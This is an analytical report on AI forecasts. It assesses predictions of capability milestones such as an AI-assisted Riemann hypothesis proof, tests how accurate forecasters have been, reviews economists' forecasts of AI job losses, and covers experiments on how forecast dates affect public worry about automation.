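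The scenario did better on the speed of AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt had thought that progress in 2025 might be faster than it was, but had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

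### The Riemann hypothesis and the prize rules

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median answer was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, that September.

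The panel's forecast was much too low on the mathematics, but it may still score well because the question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of computer code instead of a traditional paper, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). If a qualifying publication appears in 2027, Clay could recognize the proof in 2029. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem Clay has settled so far, seven years passed between publication and Clay's announcement. A similar delay would push recognition past the end of 2030.

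Clay has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the panel's question, five specialists must also agree that people would probably not have found the solution without AI. That may be harder to settle because the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

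Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had studied these rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2% chance by 2027, because the two-year wait meant someone would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. He gave 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He put weight on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He thought the rules might explain why the other panelists gave about half his figure for 2030.

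If Clay recognizes an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2030 and the specialists agree, Mayland's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.36 and the median expert's will have 0.63 (lower is better). Otherwise, Mayland's will have 0.16 and the expert's 0.04. The same solution could lead to either outcome, so how quickly a committee acts may determine which forecast scores better.

A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asks when an AI will solve one of the problems while "operating independently" and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not meet the condition of independence, because Alpöge directed the work at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a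 longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him without identifying the forecasts he meant.

### The State of AI Report's own grades

Few publications score their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and industry, has ended each edition since 2018 with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half.

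The State of AI Report's predictions have deadlines but no probabilities, so their Brier score and calibration can't be calculated. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for events that the forecasters thought had a 30% chance and poor for events they were sure of. The Report argues that most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that predicting no change would score well but tell readers little. Yet four of its correct predictions, listed in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), were that something would not change much: self-driving cars would stay largely in research, Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, Nvidia's rivals would not weaken its market position, and countries would make only limited progress on governing AI together.

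The writers also grade themselves, sometimes generously. They predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of one of two music charts, and counted a hit partly because another song had reached number 27 in Germany. They predicted that a smaller image-recognition model would match the best one, and counted a hit when it scored 89.53% against 90.88%. They also predicted that an AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. The next edition widened this to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit, although the Report says it never edits the original wording. Grading these three as partly right would lower the hit rate to 43%, or to 55% if partly right predictions get half credit, so they have little effect on the overall result.

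The Report analyzed its first 59 graded predictions by topic. With half credit for partly correct predictions, it scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each. The Report did better at predicting what AI companies would build than what dealmakers and governments would do within a year.

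Many of the failed predictions were too early. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen by 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. One of the 2026 edition's nine new predictions reads only "AGI 2027", with no definition that a grader could apply.

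### Errors by horizon and by kind of target

Forecasts usually become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but accuracy doesn't decline steadily across these records. The one-year forecasts in the 2025 survey came close on benchmarks. The XPT forecasters, looking two or three years ahead, gave the AI results that occurred an average chance of 10% to 25%. The 2016 researchers, looking five and a half years ahead, were almost exactly right about how many tasks AI would do.

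The differences between the records explain some of this. The 2016 list mixed language tasks with games and robots, so errors in opposite directions cancelled, while the XPT's AI questions concerned only language and mathematics. The XPT forecasts were also made just before the release of ChatGPT, when the next three years were hard to forecast. The records also come from different people. A fair test of the horizon's effect would require asking one group to forecast the same quantity for several dates, as LEAP does for 2027, 2030 and 2040, and waiting until all of them have passed.

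The kind of target makes a clearer difference. In the 2025 survey, the forecasters' ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time for benchmarks but only 58% of the time for revenue. A benchmark has a known scale and a recent trend that a forecaster can extend. Revenue also depends on customers, prices and the supply of computing power, and Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on effects in the wider world. Respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern.

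A forecast can also be right about a benchmark but a poor guide to real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. On that measure, he thinks the original *AI 2027* forecasts were more than a hundred times too high. He acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. They forecast METR's measure, which uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and warned that real work could be quite different.

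AI's performance on real work is also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR found similar unevenness in its November tests, and Newsroom America adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because progress is this uneven, a forecaster could predict every coding benchmark correctly and still be years off on when AI can do a researcher's whole job.

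### What short-run accuracy says about distant dates

Accurate short-run forecasters have not so far tended to expect the same distant date. If they did, that would be a reason to believe the date. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they did not tend to give similar estimates of catastrophic risk, though most of the tournament's settled questions had nothing to do with AI.

The 2025 survey is a closer match, since all its questions concerned AI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. This small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

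The two groups made different forecasts (the earlier group expected higher FrontierMath scores, for example), but one year was too short to show which group's forecasts were better. Benchmark forecasts may also be the wrong thing to compare, because people can agree about future scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who then expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether high benchmark scores mean AGI is close, so scores that rose as both expected would not show which of them is right.

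The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* draws a bolder conclusion from the same survey. According to the post, the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for 2030. The word "naively" matters because people with later dates did about as well, as the same post reports. By the same reasoning, their accuracy would indicate that AI was on track for a later date.

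Three of the project's staff who shared their names placed 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. But other staff may have chosen not to share theirs. Each of the three did worst on a question where they had expected too much progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two.

A short-run error can be stronger evidence against a distant forecast than a short-run success is for it. Someone who gave a 2% chance to an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was probably wrong about something that also affects later dates, such as how quickly language models learn to reason. That is a reason to move their distant dates earlier, though it doesn't show by how much. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecasts averaged less than 10% for the four AI results, and their median was 1% for Nick Bostrom affirming the existence of AGI by 2030.

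That question will be among the next to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the domain experts' forecast at 9%, against the 3% reported earlier for experts of all kinds. The 9% is probably higher because it covers only AI specialists. If Bostrom affirms AGI by the end of 2030, the superforecasters will have a Brier score of 0.98 and the domain experts 0.83, both poor scores. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, but that will be little evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050.

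## Expert forecasts of when AI will take jobs

A forecaster can correctly predict the year AI will reach a capability and still be wrong by decades about when it will affect jobs. Employers have to adopt the technology and reorganize work around it, and customers may respond to lower prices by buying more. Even the researchers' date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which ignores adoption, is not a forecast of unemployment.

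### From a capability to a lost job

Paralegals help lawyers by reviewing contracts, preparing documents and dealing with clients. Suppose reviewing contracts takes 40% of their working hours, and in 2027 AI becomes able to do it as well as they can.

That date is when AI could do the work, but whether firms use it also depends on cost. A law firm has to pay for the software and for a lawyer to check its work, and if the lawyer rereads every contract, the firm may save nothing. Even a cheaper system takes time to spread, because firms have to connect it to their files and persuade clients and insurers to accept it. It also spreads unevenly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models adoption one piece of work at a time, so that AI reviews some contracts while people review others.

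As AI takes over contracts, paralegals can spend more time on their other tasks, and each can handle more cases. The firm needs fewer paralegals only if the number of cases doesn't grow to match, and cheaper legal work may bring in new clients. AI may also create tasks, such as preparing files for the software or answering clients who dispute its conclusions.

Here are three invented outcomes for 2030, all following from the same capability date:

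| | Slow adoption | Slow adoption, strong demand | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts that AI reviews | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Time saved on each | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Extra cases because prices fall | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| New tasks, as a share of the original hours | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Change in paralegals' total hours | −5% | +8% | −36% |

For the first column, the calculation is (1 − 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80) × 1.10 + 0.03 = 0.954, a fall of about 5%. A firm that loses 5% of its paralegals every year to retirement and other jobs could make that reduction by not replacing them for a year. Nobody would be fired, but some people who would have become paralegals would have to find other work. Layoffs, job openings, total employment and the unemployment rate can therefore change in different years, so a forecast of "job loss" has to specify which one it means.

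Korinek and colleagues apply similar steps to the whole American economy up to 2030. In their middle scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge-work tasks by then, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, but firms have not fully adopted it. Employment in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) falls by about 4%. In the extreme scenario, AI is more capable, spreads faster, automates 90% of the work it touches and creates no new cognitive tasks. Employment in those occupations falls 21.5% below its mid-2026 level, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. Unemployment also depends on how quickly displaced workers find other work, which can be hard when it requires different skills, as when a software engineer tries to become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities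 to the scenarios and say they are not predictions.

### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper issued by both the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it, about 3%, and the final sample included two from the group of especially well-known economists. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited made little difference.

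The survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, much like those in LEAP's first survey. In the rapid one, AI outperforms all paralegals and customer service agents as well as freelance programmers. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy with no assumption about AI and again under each scenario. These are the economists' answers, as averages for the probabilities and medians for the rest:

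| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Unlike the unemployment rate, it falls when people give up looking. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and economists expected it to fall to 61.0% by 2030, or to 59.3% if AI progressed rapidly. The rate would probably fall without AI too, because the population is aging.

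Karger and colleagues estimate AI's share of the decline by comparing scenarios. In 2050, the forecast for the rapid scenario, which economists gave a 14% chance, is 4.2 points below the forecast for the slow one. That is about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. The headline of Semafor's report, Chivers (2026), *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, omits both the year and the scenario, although the article mentions "the fastest scenarios".

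The economists considered a wide range of outcomes possible. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist saw about a 10% chance that fewer than 45.5% of adults would be in the labor force in 2050, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labor force.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

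Economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI capabilities or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by fitting a probability curve to each economist's answers and dividing up the variance of the combined forecast. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about the effects of a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects contributed 40% and disagreement about scenarios 0.2%.

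The economists' raw answers make this result less surprising. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%. Forecast growth is roughly one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so that 13-point difference in probability changes a growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. But the middle half of their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

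The economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI itself. Both could be right, because the survey included few people who expect the fastest progress. The calculation also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those two is likelier counts as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different AI capabilities when they read "rapid". They think this mattered little, because most participants who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

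Readers who now expect faster AI progress than the economists did can apply their own probabilities to the forecasts in the table. Weighting the growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same figure they gave directly. Weights of 50% for rapid progress, 35% for moderate and 15% for slow raise this to 2.9% and lower participation in 2050 from 57.6% to 56.3%. Averaging medians is only approximate, but more than tripling the chance of rapid progress changes the economists' forecasts very little. If they are badly wrong about jobs, they are more likely to have misjudged the effects of rapid progress than its probability.

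### AI use at work and junior hiring

Adoption should show up before job losses. The economists in the same survey expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of American work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024, or 24.2% if AI progress was rapid. Their median forecast for 2050 was 40%. These forecasts don't measure job losses, because an assisted hour is still an hour of human work.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about junior hiring at the 15 top technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of new hires, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected this drop to last, with the share staying near 7% and reaching 7.8% in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10% by then. Some experts attributed the low share to AI, saying companies can combine outsourcing with AI tools and hire mainly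 mid-level staff, while others pointed to the wider economy. The forecasts cover only the junior share of hires, which could stay at 7% even if the companies hired half as many people.

### Company leaders' dated warnings

The best-known dated claim about job loss comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported him as saying in an interview, in Axios's paraphrase, that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". It quoted him directly describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios called one very possible scenario.

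The period he named runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The warning includes a number and a range of dates but no probability, only the word "could", and nobody defined an entry-level white-collar job. The unemployment figure is easier to check because the government publishes the rate every month.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei agreed that companies take time to adopt new technology. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, summarizes this as the reason Amodei's prediction covered entry-level work over one to five years instead of an instant collapse. Amodei also argued that startups would replace companies that moved too slowly.

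News outlets shortened the warning in several ways. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cause up to 20% unemployment* kept only the top of each range, "up to 20%" and "within five years". The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI* dropped "could" and the date, though the article has both. Fortune (2026) described the January version as a prediction that the jobs "will be eliminated". The November 2026 headline *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque 2026) left out "entry-level", which greatly increases the number of jobs said to be at risk. Researchers have shortened the warning too. Karger and colleagues give his horizon as "within the next five years".

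Repeating a forecast range also moves its deadline. Amodei gave the same range in a television interview in November 2025 and again in January 2026, so the last year of the warning moved from 2030 to 2031. A year after the November 2025 interview, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* retold it as a warning about "the next five years", which readers would naturally take to mean until late 2031. Repeating a range can be legitimate, as in the earlier example of a constant yearly chance, but without a probability for a fixed year, nobody can tell whether Amodei has changed his mind.

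The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) presented an unemployment rate from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios as a share of jobs lost. The rate, 17.9% among cognitive workers, applies only to the extreme scenario. It is less than one in five, and an unemployed worker may have left a job that somebody else now does.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. He expected this to eventually reduce the need for human programmers, but gave no date for that. Axios reported that he and others had said mid-level coders would be unnecessary soon, "perhaps in this calendar year", which applied his date for the capability to the job losses.

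### What has happened since

In June 2026, 13 months after Amodei's warning, American unemployment was 4.2%. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory also forecast that AI would not make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. His forecast conflicts with the earliest timing in Amodei's warning, but both could turn out to be right, because a sharp rise in 2028 or 2029 would fit both forecasts.

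Amodei has changed his account of how AI will affect jobs more than he has changed his forecast dates. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, workers would do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. In the paralegal example, employment would hold steady only if customers wanted about ten times as much work. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

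Young workers are the main exception to an otherwise stable job market. McCrory found that companies had slowed their hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not closely linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI caused the declines, employers that adopted it should have cut back more.

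Chivers reports that many skeptical economists blame high interest rates for graduate unemployment and suspect that companies which attribute layoffs to AI are covering for bad management. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often argued that technologies spread slowly, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as examples, and also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, has estimated that AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it affects are either of low value or too hard to automate reliably.

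These arguments are strongest for the next few years and weaker for a machine that can do nearly all cognitive work, which, unlike electricity, could help to install itself. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed too close to past values because the survey displayed historical data so prominently. Korinek and colleagues add that the calm so far is consistent with either modest effects from AI or a much larger change that has barely begun. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a quiet 2026 is weak evidence for either.

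### The public and AI experts over 20 years

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the public was more likely than AI experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| More jobs overall | 5% | 19% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
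| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |

The experts were less worried about the total number of jobs but much more worried about jobs for drivers and lawyers. These answers are compatible if the experts expect new work to replace the jobs lost in those occupations. About a third of them thought AI would make little difference to the total.

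Pew's question specifies a period but not how many jobs would be lost, so someone who expects 1% fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects 50% fewer. The 64% is also a share of people, not a probability.

The public looks less pessimistic when asked for numbers. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public expected a participation rate of 60.0% in 2050, compared with 58.3% for economists. If progress was rapid, the public expected 57.7% and economists 55.0%. The two surveys used different samples, and a person can expect fewer jobs but only a small decline. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find a new job. When they put the median answers into their model, cognitive employment fell by about 4% by 2030.

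## How forecast dates affect public worry about job loss

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, who also worked on the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, tested whether Americans worry more when AI is forecast to replace workers in two years rather than 36. Nearer dates did not reliably make people more worried about job loss or more willing to support government action.

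### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts who predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth, a control group, read no forecast.

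Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining, more funding for AI research, and a universal basic income.

Menon and Zhang report in The Journal of Politics that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation (abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). When they pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

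The pooled comparison measures the effect of reading that AI could replace nurses and engineers, whatever the year. Menon and Zhang found little effect of the year itself, which can only be measured by comparing the three dates.

### Conflicting reports of the result

Other accounts of the experiment differ on the effect of the date. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports near the top that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but further down that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about the next decade than the 2026 forecast did.

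The first statement is the hardest to believe because it contradicts both the abstract and the rest of the release. The writer may have confused reading any forecast with reading an early one. The finding about 2060 fits the abstract, since the word "generally" allows one exception in the opposite direction. But a significant effect for 2060 and no significant effect for 2026 would not prove that the two dates had different effects.

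Neither the abstract nor the release gives effect sizes or confidence intervals, so here is an invented example. Suppose each group had 610 people, a yes-or-no question measured worry, and about half the control group was worried.

| Group | Share worried | Difference from control | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 50% | | |
| 2026 | 54% | 4 points | 5.6 points |
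| 2030 | 54% | 4 points | 5.6 points |
| 2060 | 57% | 7 points | 5.6 points |
| All three forecasts | 55% | 5 points | 4.6 points |

In this example, only the 2060 forecast significantly raises worry on its own, though the three forecasts pooled together also do. The pooled comparison needs a smaller difference to reach significance because it includes more people. The 2060 forecast raises worry only three points more than the 2026 forecast, well short of the 5.6 needed for a significant difference. All the published findings could therefore be true even if the date made no difference. ScienceBlog's comparison may describe the averages correctly without showing that a distant date worries people more.

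The significant result for 2060 could also be due to chance. If no forecast had any effect, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The three tests here aren't independent because they share a control group, but the risk is similar.

With groups of 610, the experiment would detect an eight-point difference between two dates about four times out of five, but would usually miss a difference of three or four points. The result counts against the idea that a nearer date causes alarm, but a small effect remains possible.

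Menon and Zhang tested whether a forecast changes how much people worry about losing jobs to AI. A forecast can fail to change this because people are already worried, so the experiment did not show that people are unworried, despite the release's headline. In 2024, 64% of American adults already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

### Why a nearer date might not add worry

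Menon and Zhang suspect that many people found the 2026 forecast hard to believe and the 2060 forecast more credible. Suppose a reader gives the 2026 forecast a 10% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 60% chance. The early date will worry this reader more only if losing a job in two years seems more than six times as bad as losing one in 36 years. It might seem so to a 30-year-old, but a 60-year-old will have retired long before 2060 and should not worry about that date.

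Some evidence suggests that the public finds early dates less plausible than experts do. In its LEAP survey in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, and the public's median year was seven years later than the experts'. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible their readers found each forecast, which they could have done by asking them or by attributing the same date to sources with good and bad records. ScienceBlog also reports that the 2060 forecast raised worry about the next decade, which credibility can't easily explain. Someone who believes the 2060 forecast has less reason to worry about 2030, unless they expect job losses to build up gradually.

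Another explanation is that people had already made up their minds. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". According to UC Merced's release, people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but the change was small. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of how worried people would be if they believed in an early date. If reading "2026" instead of "2060" moved the date a person expects to lose their job from 15 years away to 14, their worry would hardly change, even if worry depends strongly on the expected date.

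Menon and Zhang based their study on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. On this view, a risk should feel more pressing as its date approaches. Their results don't support that prediction for job loss, and they note that other research also found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

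In an experiment with more than 10,000 people, participants who read different accounts of AI were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss, bias and disinformation than about hypothetical threats to humanity, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. This seems to favor the theory, but the risks differ in kind as well as in date. People may worry more about losing a job than about extinction because job loss is more familiar, and might do so even if both were due in the same year. Menon and Zhang tested the effect of time better by keeping the harm the same and changing the year.

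Risks can also feel close for reasons unrelated to forecast dates. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), workers watched videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation, which affected their support for restrictions on the technology, such as a tax on automation. A paralegal may learn more from watching software review a contract than from a forecast that gives a year.

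### What a survey from March 2024 leaves open

When Menon and Zhang tested the 2026 forecast in 2024, it was two years ahead. With 2026 almost over, an equally near forecast would now name 2028. People may find that date more believable than they found 2026, because AI has improved so much since 2024, or less believable, because they remember earlier warnings that did not come true. The 2024 answers can't show which effect is stronger.

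Americans have also read many more forecasts since then. *Why AI (Probably) Won't Take Your Job* (Lehman, March 2026) describes what office workers had been reading over the previous few months, including Dario Amodei's warning about jobs (which Lehman retold without the words "entry-level"), a viral post by the investor Matt Shumer, who wrote that nothing done on a computer was safe "in the medium term", and a scenario from Citrini Research in which AI displaces workers on a large scale within two years. Lehman contrasted these with a survey of 6,000 chief executives who expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7% over three years.

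A control group that has not already seen a forecast is harder to find in 2026 than in 2024. If most respondents already know the warnings, one more should change their answers less than it would have in 2024, even if forecasts as a whole have had a large effect on public opinion. One more warning could also have a larger effect than before, if people who ignored earlier warnings start to take repeated ones seriously.

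Menon and Zhang also surveyed each person only once, right after they read one short text, so their results can't show whether an effect fades within a week or grows as people hear the same date from several sources. Later researchers could survey the same people more than once, or ask about particular AI systems instead of AI in general.

### Changing the period in the question

The chapter *Trend across time* describes an earlier test of the effect of dates, which Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They asked whether people agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". One group was asked about the next 10 years, one about the next 20 and one about the next 50, while a fourth was given no time period.

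More people disagreed than agreed, and about a quarter of each group answered "don't know". Agreement seemed to rise slightly as the period lengthened, but the differences between the groups were not significant. This puzzled Zhang and Dafoe, because machines should be able to do more human work in 50 years than in 10, which should make people more pessimistic about the longer period. They suggested that people might expect disruption over the next ten years and then recovery as institutions adapt. In support, they noted that the median respondent gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist within ten years.

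This explanation may not be needed, because each respondent saw only one period and many may have given their general opinion of automation without paying much attention to the number of years. If Zhang and Dafoe had asked the same people about 10 and 50 years, respondents would have had to compare the two.

In the 2018 experiment, Zhang and Dafoe varied the period that respondents had to think about, without showing them a forecast. In the 2024 experiment, Menon and Zhang varied what experts had supposedly predicted. Neither team found that the date made much difference.

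### Changing the size of the loss

In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) varied the share of jobs at risk instead of the date. In May and June 2024 they surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, mostly in kinds of work that generative AI is likely to affect. Some respondents read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs "in the future", and others read the same sentence with 47%. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

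Aoki and colleagues left out the date on purpose because the estimates they used had none. They also changed what the estimates meant. The original studies had calculated how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, meaning that machines might be able to do some or all of the work. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents might interpret "exposed" in different ways, but they admit that "replaced" may give a more negative impression of AI. Respondents therefore read a more alarming claim than the original studies had made, as newspaper readers often do.

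Respondents said what percentage of jobs they expected generative AI to replace within 1, 5 and 10 years, both before and after reading the expert estimate. Menon and Zhang did not measure each person's beliefs beforehand. For the ten-year period, 59% of Japanese respondents and 46% of Americans gave the same figure both times. For the one-year period, about 20% of Americans and 10% of Japanese respondents moved away from the expert estimate.

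The paper's regression table gives the average change for each percentage point of difference between the expert estimate and the respondent's own. The two estimates are 33 points apart, so multiplying by 33 gives the approximate effect of reading 47% instead of 14%:

| Period | Effect on expected share of jobs replaced, Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 years | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
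| 10 years | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |

These effects are small, given that the second estimate is more than three times the first. According to the paper's text, a one-point difference in the estimate moves people's ten-year expectation by ten points. The table implies about a tenth of a point, so the text seems to contain a mistake with percentages.

People changed their long-run expectations more than their short-run ones. Aoki and colleagues suggest that respondents may rely more on experts when they are less certain themselves, or may assume that a forecast without a date is about the distant future. If the second explanation is right, leaving the date out of a warning makes it sound less urgent.

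Confidence also mattered, at least for some periods. Among Americans asked about the next ten years, those unsure of their first answer moved about three times as far toward the expert estimate as those who were confident. This supports the idea that forecasts have less effect on people with settled beliefs, although the estimate was of the number of jobs, not the year.

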